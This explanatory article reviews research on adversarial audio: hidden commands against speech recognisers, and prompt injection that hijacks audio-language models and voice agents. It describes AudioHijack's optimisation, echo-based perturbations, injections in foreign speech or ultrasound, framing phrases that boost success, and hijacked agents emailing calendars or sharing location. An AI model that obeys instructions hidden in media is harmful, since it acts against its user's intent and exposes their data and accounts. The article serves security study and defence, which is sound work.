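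It is less clear how often the attack worked, because later researchers give different figures. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021), the paper that introduced Occam, reports a success rate of about 50 per cent for files and only "under 100 per cent" for sounds played aloud. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, give about 60 per cent for files and 50 per cent over the air. Both papers say the attack needed about 1,500 queries for each sound. Fang and colleagues add that the method relies on confidence scores, which some services return with a transcript but many real systems do not provide.

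Fang and colleagues designed ZQ-Attack to work without queries. The attacker computes a sound using models they already have, then tries it on the target. This is difficult because a perturbation made for one recogniser rarely works on another. When Fang and colleagues tested Carlini and Wagner's method on four online services, none of the ten commands succeeded. Earlier research they cite found the same problem even between recognisers with the same design.

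Two features of ZQ-Attack help with this. It looks for a perturbation that produces the command in four recognisers at once, two of each main modern type. It also starts with a spoken version of the command, mixed into a song as quietly as the four recognisers allow, and then refines it. Any good recogniser can pick out speech from music to some extent, so the attack probably succeeds partly because of the quiet speech, not only because of the adversarial perturbation. Some listeners could also hear speech in the music.

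Fang and colleagues got all ten commands through on the four services, from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI. They report the same result over the air for Siri on an iPhone 13 and Alexa on a second-generation Echo Dot. These 100 per cent rates depend on generous counting. For each device, the researchers made ten versions of each command and played each version up to three times, and they counted a command as a success if any version worked. On average, 6.6 of the ten versions worked. The loudspeaker was about 10 centimetres from the device, in a quiet office.

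These attacks also show the effect of the room. The song had about 155 times the power of the perturbation in the files for the online services, but only about 38 times in the versions for Siri and Alexa, so the perturbation in those versions was roughly four times as strong relative to the music.

Using several recognisers helped. With one of the four, about 81 per cent of the commands worked on the online services, compared with 99 per cent for two and 100 per cent for all four. Fang and colleagues tried a further 20 commands, such as "reset password" and "turn off the fan", and all four services transcribed every one as intended.

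### Newer recognisers

Most of these results are for older systems. DeepSpeech, Lingvo and the version of Kaldi in the tests date from 2019 or earlier, and Sphinx is older still. Fang and colleagues tested Alexa before Amazon introduced Alexa+. Success rates can also change when a company updates its recogniser without announcing it. Fang and colleagues ran another attack, KENKU, for comparison. It worked on Microsoft's service but failed on every command with Alibaba's, and they suspect that Alibaba had updated its recogniser in the meantime.

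There is little reason to think greater accuracy solves the problem. Fang and colleagues attacked 16 open-source recognisers, and the more accurate ones tended to be easier targets. For two older models, Jasper and QuartzNet, the perturbation could be at most about 13 or 14 decibels quieter than the song. For the large version of OpenAI's Whisper, it could be almost 24 decibels quieter. The researchers guess that a better recogniser also picks up fainter traces of a command. Some targets would also have been easier to attack because they were larger versions of the models used to compute the sounds. Whisper was not one of these, though, and all ten commands also worked on Whisper large-v3, OpenAI's latest at the time.

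For 2025 and 2026, the evidence on recognisers that only produce text is much weaker. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey published in 2026, still cites Occam and Devil's Whisper as its examples of black-box attacks, and both are at least about five years old. The clearest recent result is the 2026 attack on audio-language models mentioned earlier, which also worked against commercial voice agents and shows that at least some current models that take in sound have the same basic weakness. Neither that result nor the 2024 figures establish a success rate for the recognisers now used by Siri, Alexa or Google's assistant.

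## Hidden instructions to audio-language models and voice agents

A successful attack on a speech recogniser produces a false transcript, and separate software decides what to do with it. An audio-language model takes in the sound, works out what the user wants and composes the reply itself. If developers give it tools, such as web search or an email account, it becomes a voice agent. A hidden instruction can then make it search for, download or send something in the user's name.

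### One input for requests and recordings

The first voice products based on large language models still worked from a transcript. Transcribing was slow and lost the tone of voice and the background sound, and newer models skip it. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Some audio-language models turn sound into tokens too, by matching each short stretch to the nearest entry in a fixed list. Others turn sound into strings of numbers that they process alongside the text, and at least one model does both.

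In all these designs, the user's request and the recording they want processed end up in the same sequence. If someone uploads a recording of a meeting and asks for a summary, the model should treat only the request as an instruction. It has learned to use context to tell the two apart, but nothing reliably stops it from acting on an instruction inside the recording. In prompt injection, a third party exploits this weakness by placing an instruction in material that a model will process, and the model follows it as if the user had given it. Prompt injection also happens with text, but the request and the material are harder to tell apart in audio because the user may speak the request as well.

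Much of the earlier research on attacking these models dealt with jailbreaks, in which users write the request themselves to get forbidden answers and don't need to hide the attack from anyone. In a prompt injection, the attacker controls only the recording, does not know what the user will ask, and has to keep the user from noticing the instruction in the audio.

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) were the first to demonstrate such an attack with sound, in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. According to Chen and colleagues, the attack altered sounds so that the model's own reply contained the attacker's instruction. A chatbot processes its earlier replies along with each new message, so an instruction planted in one reply can influence the rest of the conversation. The demonstration consisted of case studies on two models, with no limit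 on how much the sounds could be altered, so people could hear the changes. It did not establish how often such an attack would work or whether a user would notice it.

### How AudioHijack steers a model

Chen and colleagues addressed both questions with AudioHijack, a white-box attack they published in April 2026 and presented in May at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They describe three ways for an attacker's audio to reach a model. A user may upload a song or a video, someone in an online meeting may speak while an AI assistant takes notes, or an agent may fetch media from web pages and chat messages by itself. In each case the attacker can alter the recording but cannot see or change the user's request.

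The team computed a change to the recording that makes the model begin its reply with words of the attacker's choosing. They rejected the more obvious approach of mixing in a quiet spoken command because people can hear such a command and some of the models do not follow spoken instructions at all. A language model produces its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, including the reply so far. Once a reply begins by agreeing to email the user's calendar to some address, the most likely continuation is a call to the calendar tool. In some tests, the attacker's chosen words were the tool call itself, in the format that software reads.

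The computation has three parts:

minimise E + β·A + α·D

E is the average loss over many requests that a user might make, and it measures how far the model is from giving the chosen reply. Averaging over requests has the same purpose as Qin and colleagues' averaging over simulated rooms.

A measures how far the model's attention to the recording falls below a set minimum. Whenever the model computes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that sets its influence on the result. The team noticed that when an attack failed on an unfamiliar request, the weights had shifted from the recording to the request. They therefore set a floor κ for the total weight W on the recording, and defined A as the shortfall, max(κ − W, 0). If the floor is 0.20 and the recording receives 0.15, A is 0.05; if the recording receives 0.20 or more, A is zero. D limits the audible change, and β and α set how much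 A and D count.

Tests on one model, Voxtral-Mini, suggest that the variety of requests mattered more than the attention term. Sounds computed for a single request worked with 18 to 65 per cent of new requests, depending on the misbehaviour and on whether the attention term was included. Sounds computed for many requests worked with more than 77 per cent of new requests, and the attention term added 1 to 14 percentage points for these sounds.

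Models that match sound to the nearest entry in a fixed list of tokens posed an extra problem. The nudging procedure depends on measuring whether a tiny change has brought the output closer to the target, but in these models most tiny changes have no effect, and then one suddenly switches the token. AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026) describes how this interferes with the usual method. The team got round it by calculating the adjustments as if the model used a weighted mixture of entries, which changes smoothly.

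### Thirteen open models

Chen and colleagues tested AudioHijack on 13 models whose weights anyone can download, and defined six kinds of misbehaviour. A hijacked model might claim that the recording was empty, refuse a harmless request, state a falsehood (such as that the Earth is flat), pass on a phishing link, start talking like a pirate, or use tools without authorisation.

For the first five kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers chose ten target replies and tested each on every model with 100 requests that had not been used to compute the altered recordings. This gave 13,000 trials, though apparently from only about 130 altered recordings. Three commercial language models judged the replies. On average across the tested models, the intended misbehaviour appeared in 84 to 94 per cent of trials, depending on its kind.

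Only three of the 13 models could use tools, and the researchers gave them web search, file download, a calendar and email. The abstract reports average success rates of 79 to 96 per cent, and both figures come from these tool tests. Attacks succeeded 96 per cent of the time on average at triggering an unwanted web search, and 79 per cent at making the agent look up the user's appointments and email them to the attacker. Voxtral-Mini completed that last sequence in only 59 per cent of trials, largely because it often asked the user before sending.

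Only SpeechGPT resisted fairly well, showing the intended misbehaviour in 15 to 42 per cent of trials. It has a list of just 1,000 audio tokens, while the two other models that rely entirely on such tokens have more than 16,300 each, and the team thinks the short list left the attack too little room. Such a coarse list would be a poor defence, since it presumably loses detail from ordinary speech too. The remaining models showed the intended misbehaviour in at least 90 per cent of trials on average, and small models designed for phones were no safer than larger ones. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes corrected a planted falsehood in a later reply.

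The attack works less often in long recordings. The team altered 15 seconds of a longer clip to try to make the smallest model respond that it could not hear anything. This worked in 97 per cent of trials with a one-minute clip and 58 per cent with a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89 per cent. According to Futurism, Meng Chen, the lead author, said that an attacker can use the finished sound "no matter what the user says", a claim that the results for short recordings nearly support.

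He also said computing the sound takes about half an hour. The paper gives 32 minutes for the one-minute clip and 107 minutes for the ten-minute clip.

### Commercial agents and Microsoft's reply

The team then sent altered recordings to three commercial agents, one hosted by Microsoft and two by Mistral AI. For each kind of misbehaviour, they picked 50 attempts that had already succeeded against models running on their own machines.

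The Microsoft agent misbehaved in 53 to 98 per cent of attempts, depending on the type of misbehaviour, and the smaller Mistral agent in 52 to 97 per cent. Both are close relatives of models that the team had attacked locally. The larger Mistral agent, Voxtral Small, processes sound in the same way as the local model but uses a different language model, and its rates were lower, at 14 to 65 per cent. Phishing links had the lowest rate, probably because every character of a web address has to be right. Unauthorised tool use succeeded in 58 per cent of attempts on the Microsoft agent, 65 per cent on the smaller Mistral agent and 41 per cent on the larger one.

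These rates are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on products from companies that publish no models closely related to the ones they sell. Chen and colleagues write that transfer between different families of models remains insufficient.

Mistral did not respond to IEEE Spectrum's request for comment. In a reply quoted by Futurism, Microsoft thanked the researchers and pointed out that they tested the model through "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". Microsoft said that in practice models are often part of larger applications, and that it offers developers tools for adding further protection.

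The first point is accurate. The researchers defined the tools themselves, used placeholder addresses, and did not examine a complete product or device. But the reply does not dispute that the model followed instructions hidden in a recording, and it leaves the developer of each application to catch such instructions.

### The evidence that people would not notice

Chen and colleagues call the altered audio imperceptible. They changed the recording's echo instead of adding a perturbation. The attack starts with an echo pattern measured in a real room and adjusts it from one moment of the recording to the next until the model gives the chosen reply. In the formula, D is the difference between the altered recording and the same recording with the real room's echo. A listener should therefore hear a recording made in a slightly echoing room, without the electronic noise that an added perturbation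 can cause. The team did not try to hide the change under a masking threshold, because earlier research had found that simple filters remove perturbations hidden that way.

For speech, the altered recording was on average 29.27 decibels stronger than the change. Dividing by 20 and taking the power of ten gives the ratio of amplitudes:

10^(29.27/20) ≈ 29

So the typical amplitude of the recording was about 29 times that of the change. This figure of 29.27 decibels isn't directly comparable with the 31 decibels that Carlini and Wagner reported, because they compared their audio with the untouched original, while the researchers here compared theirs with the original after adding the room's echo. The 29.27 decibels therefore leave out the echo, and a comparison with the untouched recording would show a larger difference.

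They chose this reference for what they call a fair comparison, and the choice makes some sense. People hear echo all the time and seldom pay attention to it, so counting all of it as damage would overstate how much listeners notice. The argument is strongest for a stranger's voice message or an unfamiliar podcast, and weaker for a well-known song or a colleague in an online meeting whose voice suddenly seems to come from another room.

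The paper's PESQ measurement also counts against "imperceptible". PESQ is a program that predicts how people would rate the quality of speech, with a maximum score of about 4.5. The altered speech, again measured against the echoing version, scored 3.16, which corresponds roughly to a rating of "fair". That is clearly better than the 2.23 for an ordinary added perturbation, but an indistinguishable copy would score near the maximum.

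The measurements make it plausible that a casual listener would miss the change, but the team did not test this. According to the paper's ethics statement, no human subjects took part in any of the experiments. The team has put samples online, but people who listen to them already know that the sound has been altered.

Press reports made stronger claims. Futurism called the audio "completely undetectable to the human ear". AInauten's summary, published under Futurism's headline as *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos* (2026), described "inaudible ultrasonic sounds", although Futurism had not used the word "ultrasonic". Rzeczpospolita, a Polish national newspaper, wrote of "malicious frequencies" that the human ear cannot register in *Naukowcy alarmują. Niesłyszalne polecenia mogą manipulować sztuczną inteligencją*.

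An echo changes the strength and timing of frequencies that are already in the recording, so the signal lies in the same audible range as the speech or music around it. A filter that removes only ultrasound would therefore not stop the attack.

Futurism also opens with a scene in which a video playing in the background hijacks a smart speaker. Chen and colleagues ran the open models on their own machines and reached the commercial ones through the companies' programming interfaces, so every recording went in as a file. They report no test in which a recording was played aloud and picked up by a microphone. Perturbations made for older recognisers often failed when played this way, and it is unclear whether perturbations that resemble an echo would survive real echoes any better.

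### A second voice while the user is speaking

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who plays a hidden instruction while the user is talking to the agent. The attacker has only black-box access and cannot choose exactly when the instruction plays. For the attack to work, the model has to pick up the instruction despite a louder voice and treat it as a command.

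Researchers built a benchmark of 2,160 attack recordings covering eight areas of use, such as banking, navigation and the smart home. In one example, the user asks the agent to pay the water bill while a hidden voice tells it to approve all transfer requests. Eleven models received these recordings and had access to more than 50 simulated tools, so no real money moved. Another language model, Qwen-Max, helped judge from the replies and tool calls whose instruction each model had followed, though the researchers warn that this judge may be biased.

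Of the benchmark's ten types of attack, two are meant to be inaudible, five distort the speech or make it hard to understand, and three leave it audible but fast, in dialect or in a foreign language. The type based on DolphinAttack had the highest average success rate across all 11 models, at 82 per cent. Foreign speech averaged 72 per cent, fast speech 42 per cent and whispering only 6 per cent. The overall average was 49 per cent.

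Foreign speech works well as a hidden instruction because the models can interpret many languages, including ones the user does not understand. It doesn't require a microphone flaw or a computed perturbation.

The wording of the instruction also mattered. Liu and colleagues put various phrases before the commands to make them look like a legitimate next step. Commands succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they followed an announcement that the previous task was complete, but only 20 per cent when the opening phrase imitated the model's own reasoning. Most of the successes with imitated reasoning came from a few models that reason at length before answering. The wording, which an attacker can choose, evidently helped determine which voice the models obeyed.

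The models completed 76 per cent of users' requests without an attack and 25 per cent with one. When the hidden voice covered more of the user's speech, the models completed fewer requests, while the attack worked as well or slightly better. Even whispered attacks, which almost never took control, reduced completed requests to 23 per cent. An attacker using this method can easily disrupt an agent without managing to command it.

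### Ultrasound without a microphone

The 82 per cent for the DolphinAttack type may not reflect how well the attack works through a real microphone. Ultrasound becomes speech only when a microphone distorts it, and a file sent straight to a model does not pass through one. Liu and colleagues give the formula for the ultrasonic signal that an attacker would transmit, but they do not report playing the benchmark's samples to a real microphone. They also contrast "digital simulations" with a separate set of physical tests.

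The ultrasonic signal could not have gone into the models unchanged, because speech models commonly work with 16,000 samples per second, which can represent nothing above 8 kHz. Some step must have brought the command down into the range of speech, most likely software that imitated the microphone. If so, the models received fairly clear speech mixed with the user's voice, which would explain why this type ranked highest. The figure would then measure how models respond to a second clear voice, not how often ultrasound gets into a phone.

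The physical tests are fewer but give better evidence for that. With the sound source half a metre from the device, the average success rate over all ten types was 69 per cent when the source pointed straight at the device and 28 per cent when it pointed at right angles to it. Inaudible attacks weakened more with distance than foreign speech did. At two to five metres, foreign speech still worked in 10 of 12 combinations of model and distance. On the Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial product, inaudible instructions succeeded about 60 per cent of the time in a study with volunteers. In a demonstration on the same phone, a hidden command made it start sharing the user's live location and text the link to the attacker.

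### Whether better hearing brings more exposure

Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the most exposed model in the benchmark, with an average attack success rate of 69.10 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the least exposed, at 26.95 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that better audio processing may make a model more sensitive to hidden instructions. They also note that Flash-Lite completed only 42 per cent of ordinary requests when not under attack. Because it often fails to carry out instructions in general, it will often fail to carry out an attacker's as well.

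Their figures for all 11 models allow a rough test. The last column below divides attack success by ordinary competence.

| Model | Ordinary requests completed, no attack (%) | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Attack success ÷ requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 93.5 | 45.10 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 93.0 | 69.10 | 0.74 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat-8B | 87.5 | 53.05 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o Audio Preview | 83.0 | 49.60 | 0.60 |
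| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 59.70 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 82.0 | 55.55 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 79.5 | 56.40 | 0.71 |
| MiMo-Audio-7B | 66.5 | 44.30 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5 | 50.50 | 0.77 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 61.5 | 32.85 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.0 | 26.95 | 0.64 |

Competence and attack success rise together, with a correlation of about 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. But much of this comes from the weakest models. Without Flash-Lite the correlation is 0.63, and among the six models that completed more than 80 per cent of ordinary requests it is close to zero. The last column shows no trend. Flash-Lite was more exposed relative to its competence than Qwen3-Omni-Flash, the most competent model. Eleven models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the overall pattern could come largely from weak models failing at everything.

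Competence and exposure were related in opposite ways in the two largest families of models. Exposure rose with competence among the Gemini models, but the newest Qwen model was both the most competent and the least exposed in its family.

How often a model completes requests is also a poor measure of how well it hears, because the model must also understand the task and call the right tool. The results for badly distorted speech are a better measure. When the researchers scrambled the spectrum of the command, Gemini 3 Pro still followed it 66 per cent of the time and Flash-Lite 4 per cent. That gap is much wider than the one for the DolphinAttack type (92 against 64.5 per cent), as one would expect if Gemini 3 Pro recovers words that weaker models lose. Similarly, Fang and colleagues found in 2024 that more accurate recognisers tended to be easier targets. Yet Qwen3-Omni-Flash followed the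 scrambled commands only 26.5 per cent of the time, so a highly competent model need not be this vulnerable.

A proper test would keep the language model the same and change only the part that processes sound. Neither paper did this. The AudioHijack results do not answer the question either, because the attacker computed a separate sound for each model, and small and large models failed almost equally often.

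Google and OpenAI have released newer models than the ones in this benchmark. If these follow the Gemini pattern, they will be easier to command with a hidden voice. The Qwen results suggest this is avoidable, but Liu and colleagues do not establish why Qwen3-Omni-Flash was harder to hijack.

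## What human listeners notice

Security researchers use the word "imperceptible" for several different results. Some mean that listeners could not write down the hidden words, though someone who understands nothing of a command may still be sure that the television just made a strange noise. Others mean that listeners rated the recording as good, or could not tell it from the original. The AudioHijack paper uses the word without any listening test.

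### Four kinds of listening test

In a transcription test by Schönherr and colleagues, 22 listeners sat in a soundproof room with headphones and typed out what they heard in 21 clips, replaying each as often as they liked. None were native English speakers, but all understood English well enough for the task. Nine clips were ordinary sentences and nine were sentences with a command hidden in them. Listeners got about 12.6 per cent of the words wrong in both sets. The only words they typed from the hidden commands were common ones, such as "is" and "the", that the spoken sentence also contained. The other three clips contained only the added sound, and nobody recognised any speech in them.

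A person can transcribe a sentence perfectly and still hear a crackle behind it, so transcription measures comprehension but gives little information about whether the listener noticed an unusual sound.

To measure the crackle, the team ran a rating test with 30 listeners. Each listener compared several unlabelled versions of a recording with the original and scored them from 0 (bad) to 100 (excellent). The versions included the original itself and an attack computed without masking, which marked the low end of the scale. The team dropped the results of three people who failed checks based on these two versions. The others nearly always scored the original close to 100 and generally scored the masked attacks between the original and the unmasked attack. The masked attacks often scored about as high as the original for only one of the nine recordings, which was of birdsong.

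Listeners need the original for comparison to give ratings like these, and Schönherr and colleagues point out that the victim of an attack would not normally know the original. A middling score also doesn't show whether the listener would have noticed anything without being asked.

Listeners can notice differences in a side-by-side comparison that they would miss in a single hearing, because they can go back and forth between the two clips. Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online, dropped three who failed easy check questions, and gave each person 20 tasks of one kind. Some heard a single clip and judged whether it had any background noise. Others heard two clips and either chose the more natural one or judged whether the two were identical. Listeners sometimes heard differences that did not exist, calling two copies of the same file different 15 per cent of the time.

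Choosing the more natural of two clips is a forced choice, in which the listener has to pick one of the answers on offer. This gives people credit for a partial impression, but some of their correct answers are lucky guesses. A simple correction assumes that a listener either hears the difference, in a share h of cases, or tosses a coin. The share of correct answers p is then

p = h + ½(1 − h), so h = 2p − 1

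In the test by Qin and colleagues, listeners preferred the clean recording to the masked attack 66 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. If listeners guessed whenever they heard no difference, a rough estimate is that they heard one in about a third of comparisons. A forced choice can also make the difference easier to notice than it would be in real life, because the possible answers suggest what to listen for.

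### What the tests found

The table below includes three further attacks. SirenAttack makes a recogniser mistake one spoken word for another. PhantomSound plays fragments of speech while the user is talking, so that the assistant mishears the request. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) accounts for masking and room effects in a single computation.

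| Attack and listeners | What listeners judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Voice Commands, noise computed for Sphinx | The words | Nobody transcribed the command |
| Schönherr and colleagues, 22 listeners | The words | 12.59% of words wrong in originals, 12.61% in altered clips |
| Schönherr and colleagues, 30 listeners | Quality from 0 to 100 | Originals near 100, masked attacks usually lower |
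| Qin and colleagues, 80 listeners over three tasks | Which of two clips is more natural | Clean audio preferred to masked attacks 66% of the time |
| SirenAttack, 200 listeners | Which of ten words they heard, and whether it sounded noisy | 93.5% of originals and 92% of altered clips named correctly; 49% of listeners found the altered clips at least a little noisy |
| PhantomSound, 20 listeners | Whether the sound was ordinary, abnormal or understandable | Fewer than half found it abnormal, and 10% did at two metres |
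| ZQ-Attack | Whether the sound was normal, and what the command was | 13.16% called normal; 3.68% of commands recognised |
| The 2023 integrated algorithm | Whether the recording was clean | 82% of originals, 36% of masked examples and 6% of masked examples built to survive a room |

In the ZQ-Attack results, listeners seldom found the sounds normal, but they hardly ever recognised the command. The attack therefore succeeded in keeping the command secret but mostly failed to avoid attention.

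The SirenAttack listeners were native English speakers who heard 20 ordinary clips and 20 altered ones, each a single spoken word. None of them heard the word the attacker wanted the machine to hear. About half found the altered clips noisy, but only 7 per cent thought the noise came from the clip. The rest blamed something else, such as their own loudspeaker. The researchers conclude that the attack is stealthy. Without a noise figure for the unaltered clips, it is hard to tell how much of the noise the attack caused, but the answers show that people can notice a flaw in a clip and attribute it to something else.

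In the PhantomSound study, volunteers pretended to speak to a voice assistant while the attack sound played at one of four distances. Most could hear it from close by, and many took it for normal noise. A few said they understood it, but what they reported was wrong. Few heard it at two metres, but this helps an attacker less than it seems to, because PhantomSound also becomes less reliable as the loudspeaker moves away from the device.

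### Surviving a room makes a command easier to hear

A perturbation has to be stronger to survive echoes. To measure how the added strength affects listeners, Qin and colleagues repeated all three tasks with recordings built to work in many simulated rooms.

| Version of the recording | Phrase recognised in simulated rooms | Listeners heard noise | Listeners picked the original as more natural | Listeners found it different from the original |
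|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's method | 0% | 66% | 82% | 76% |
| Masked | 0% | 23% | 66% | 24% |
| Built for many rooms | 63% | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Masked and built for many rooms | 50% | 83% | 89% | 71% |

The masked version is almost unnoticeable. Listeners reported noise in 23 per cent of its clips and 19 per cent of the clean ones, a difference small enough to be chance. But the machine never recognised the phrase when it was played in a simulated room. The versions it did recognise there were obvious to most listeners. Masking still helped, as people found the masked version less distorted than the unmasked one in 91 per cent of direct comparisons, but five in six listeners could hear the noise that remained.

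People's answers also depended on what else they heard. Listeners reported noise in 19 per cent of clean clips in the first round, but only 6 per cent in the second. Qin and colleagues think the obviously distorted clips made the clean ones easier to recognise. It is therefore safer to compare results within a round than between the two.

The 2023 integrated algorithm showed the same conflict. Listeners called only 6 per cent of its examples clean when the examples were both masked and robust. Masking alone also did worse than in the earlier test, as listeners called 36 per cent of those examples clean, compared with 82 per cent of the originals. The near-perfect result of 2019 may therefore depend on the recogniser, the recordings or the exact question listeners were asked, and it would be unwise to assume that masking reliably fools people.

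Qin and colleagues point out that images pose the same problem. An altered image needs more than 16 times as much distortion to fool a model through a camera as it does when it goes straight into the model as a file. Attackers who use ultrasound must similarly choose between longer range and less audible leakage from the loudspeaker.

The listeners in these tests heard clean files over headphones, while a real victim would hear a loudspeaker across a room. The echo and background noise that damage a perturbation could also cover some of the crackle. The 83 per cent figure is therefore probably too high for a busy kitchen, but the experiment did not measure by how much.

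### Understanding what one cannot write down

In the 2016 test of Hidden Voice Commands, listeners failed to transcribe the noise-like commands computed for Sphinx, and Carlini and colleagues concluded that people "believed our audio was not speech". Lepori and Firestone suspected that the test was too hard to support this conclusion. Psychologists know many cases in which people can use information they cannot report. For example, some patients with damage to the visual part of the brain cannot describe a line in front of them but can correctly answer whether it is horizontal.

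They therefore made new commands with the 2016 team's code. To make the commands as hard to understand as possible, they used the method that had fooled people best, in the version that makes no allowance for loudspeakers. They ran five experiments, each with 100 people recruited online, and preregistered them all, committing to the design and analysis in advance. In every experiment, listeners chose between two answers. The last column applies the correction for guessing given above.

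| Experiment | Correct answers | Share really heard (2p − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which of two clips contains speech? | 70.6% | 41% |
| 2. Does this clip contain speech? | 62.2% | 24% |
| 3. Which word completes the phrase? | 67.6% | 35% |
| 4. The same, with the two words shown only after the clip | 67.8% | 36% |
| 5. What is the answer to the sum? | 64.6% | 29% |

The first experiment used 54 familiar phrases and sequences, such as "laughter is the best medicine". Listeners heard each clip played forwards and backwards and said which version contained English. Reversing a clip keeps its loudness and mix of frequencies, so listeners could not succeed by picking the louder or harsher version. About 93 per cent of listeners were right more often than wrong, which suggests that the ability is common. Accuracy fell in the second experiment, where listeners heard one clip at a time and had to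 say whether it was speech. This task is closer to what happens when a strange noise comes out of a loudspeaker.

Recognising speech is easier than understanding it, so the next two experiments tested whether people understood the words. People heard, for example, "It is no use crying over spilled" and chose between "milk" and a word from another phrase, such as "medicine". Seeing the answers on the screen could have given them a hint when they replayed the clip, so in the fourth experiment the answers appeared only after the clip had ended. When Lepori and Firestone looked only at trials in which people played the clip once, 69.8 per cent of the answers were correct.

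A listener who caught only "crying" could still choose "milk". The fifth experiment addressed this by using spoken sums such as "six minus two", where missing one word usually makes the answer impossible to work out. Someone who heard only "minus" could still guess that the smaller of the two answers was right, so the researchers looked only at the sums for which this guess would be wrong. Accuracy on those sums was 67.8 per cent.

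These results suggest that the commands were not meaningless noise to people, but people understood them much less well than normal speech. Under the simple model of guessing, listeners missed the speech in a single clip about three times out of four.

The listeners had an easier job in these tests than they would at home. The instructions told them that a robot had hidden English messages in the clips, and they could usually replay a clip. The third and fourth experiments used only the 20 phrases that had been easiest to identify as speech in the second. For the sums, listeners knew to expect two digits and either "plus" or "minus". Lepori and Firestone reply that an attacker's vocabulary is narrow too, since commands to a phone tend to use words like "call" and "unlock" and short strings of digits. That would help a listener, but only one who already suspects an attack.

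The figure for the first experiment may also be somewhat high. Only 56 of the 100 people passed its attention checks. When the researchers repeated the experiment with clearer instructions for those checks, 73 passed, and accuracy fell to 63.8 per cent. The results of all five experiments remained statistically significant when the researchers included people who had failed the checks.

The experiments did not include a transcription test, so the claim that people cannot write these commands down still rests on the 2016 study. The experiments also covered only one kind of hidden command. Lepori and Firestone accept that nobody will understand ultrasound, and they expect commands embedded in normal speech to be particularly hard to make out.

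### Hearing a voice without following it

Liu and colleagues measured awareness and comprehension separately in people who were busy talking to a phone. Twenty volunteers from their laboratory, ten men and ten women, asked a Doubao AI Smartphone to check the weather and plan a route while the researchers played a hidden instruction. Each volunteer completed ten trials with each of three kinds of attack, for a total of 600 judgements. The sessions took place both indoors and outdoors.

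Few volunteers noticed or understood the inaudible attacks. Attacks that distorted the speech, for example into pulses, were often noticeable because they produced short clicks and other artefacts. The researchers think these attacks would suit noisy places, where one more odd sound attracts little attention. When commands were disguised with dialect or similar methods, volunteers might notice a second voice but not understand it.

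A command that sounds like a stranger speaking a dialect is the most awkward for a user because, in a café, it has an ordinary explanation. The user has little reason to look at the phone, as they may after hearing a click.

The study is more realistic than a headphone test because the volunteers had another task and did not know when an attack would come or what form it would take. But the 600 judgements came from only 20 people, which makes them weaker evidence than if each had come from a different person. One volunteer with sharp hearing contributes 30 judgements, and anyone might start listening for a second voice after the first few trials. The volunteers also worked in the laboratory that developed the attacks. Liu and colleagues describe the study as a focused test of perception and do not claim that it represents the population.

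### Attentive subjects and distracted households

People in a listening test are trying to notice something odd. Most of the listeners in these tests wore headphones or sat somewhere quiet, and many could replay the clips. Practice also helped: in the test by Qin and colleagues, people were about 3 per cent better at spotting altered clips in the second half of the session than in the first. At home, someone hears the sound once, from across the room, while cooking or talking. The awareness figures from these tests are therefore probably close to the upper limit for an ordinary household, for a sound of the same loudness.

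Transcription tests, by contrast, underestimate comprehension. A listener who catches only "nine-one-one" in a burst of static fails the test but has heard enough to grab the phone. People also leave out things they heard because they are unsure, bored, or do not think the detail matters. The transcription score is therefore a lower limit on what people take in, while forced choice, with its hints and familiar phrases, is closer to an upper limit. For the commands that Lepori and Firestone tested, an unprepared listener's comprehension probably lies between almost nothing and the 30 to 40 per cent in the table, and closer to the lower end, because people at home do not have two answers to choose from.

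One bias affects noticing and the other affects understanding, so they do not cancel out. People at home probably notice fewer commands than the tests imply, but when they do pay attention, they may understand more than blank test answers suggest.

Noticing a noise is also a poor warning in itself, because ordinary recordings have noise too. Suppose that one recording in a thousand carries a command that is masked and built to survive a room. At the rates that Qin and colleagues measured, a listener would hear noise in that recording 83 per cent of the time, and in about 60 of the 999 harmless ones. The chance that a noisy recording is an attack would be

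0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 59.9) ≈ 0.014

or about 1 in 73. With the version that is only masked, hearing noise would hardly change the odds at all. The figure of one in a thousand is invented, and the real rate is presumably much lower, which would make the warning weaker still. A listener who ignores a crackle is usually right to do so.

A more realistic test would play the command once while people watched a film or cooked a meal, then ask whether they had heard anything unusual. The PhantomSound and Doubao experiments partly do this by keeping people occupied, but each had only 20 listeners.

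### Age, hearing and language

Where researchers recorded age and hearing, the listeners were mostly adults with good hearing. SirenAttack's listeners were between 18 and 40. Those in the Doubao study were between 20 and 40, and all passed a hearing test. Liu and colleagues report these details because sensitivity to very high sounds varies with age and hearing, so the same attack can be silent to one person and audible to another. Qin and colleagues collected no personal details, so they could not report their listeners' ages. None of these studies compared age groups, so what follows is mostly inferred from how hearing works.

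Age should matter most for commands just below the ultrasonic range, like those that Xia and colleagues hid in online video. A teenager might hear a faint whine from a laptop when a parent hears nothing. A test on adults can therefore miss the people most likely to notice. For true ultrasound, age should matter little unless the loudspeaker leaks audible sound.

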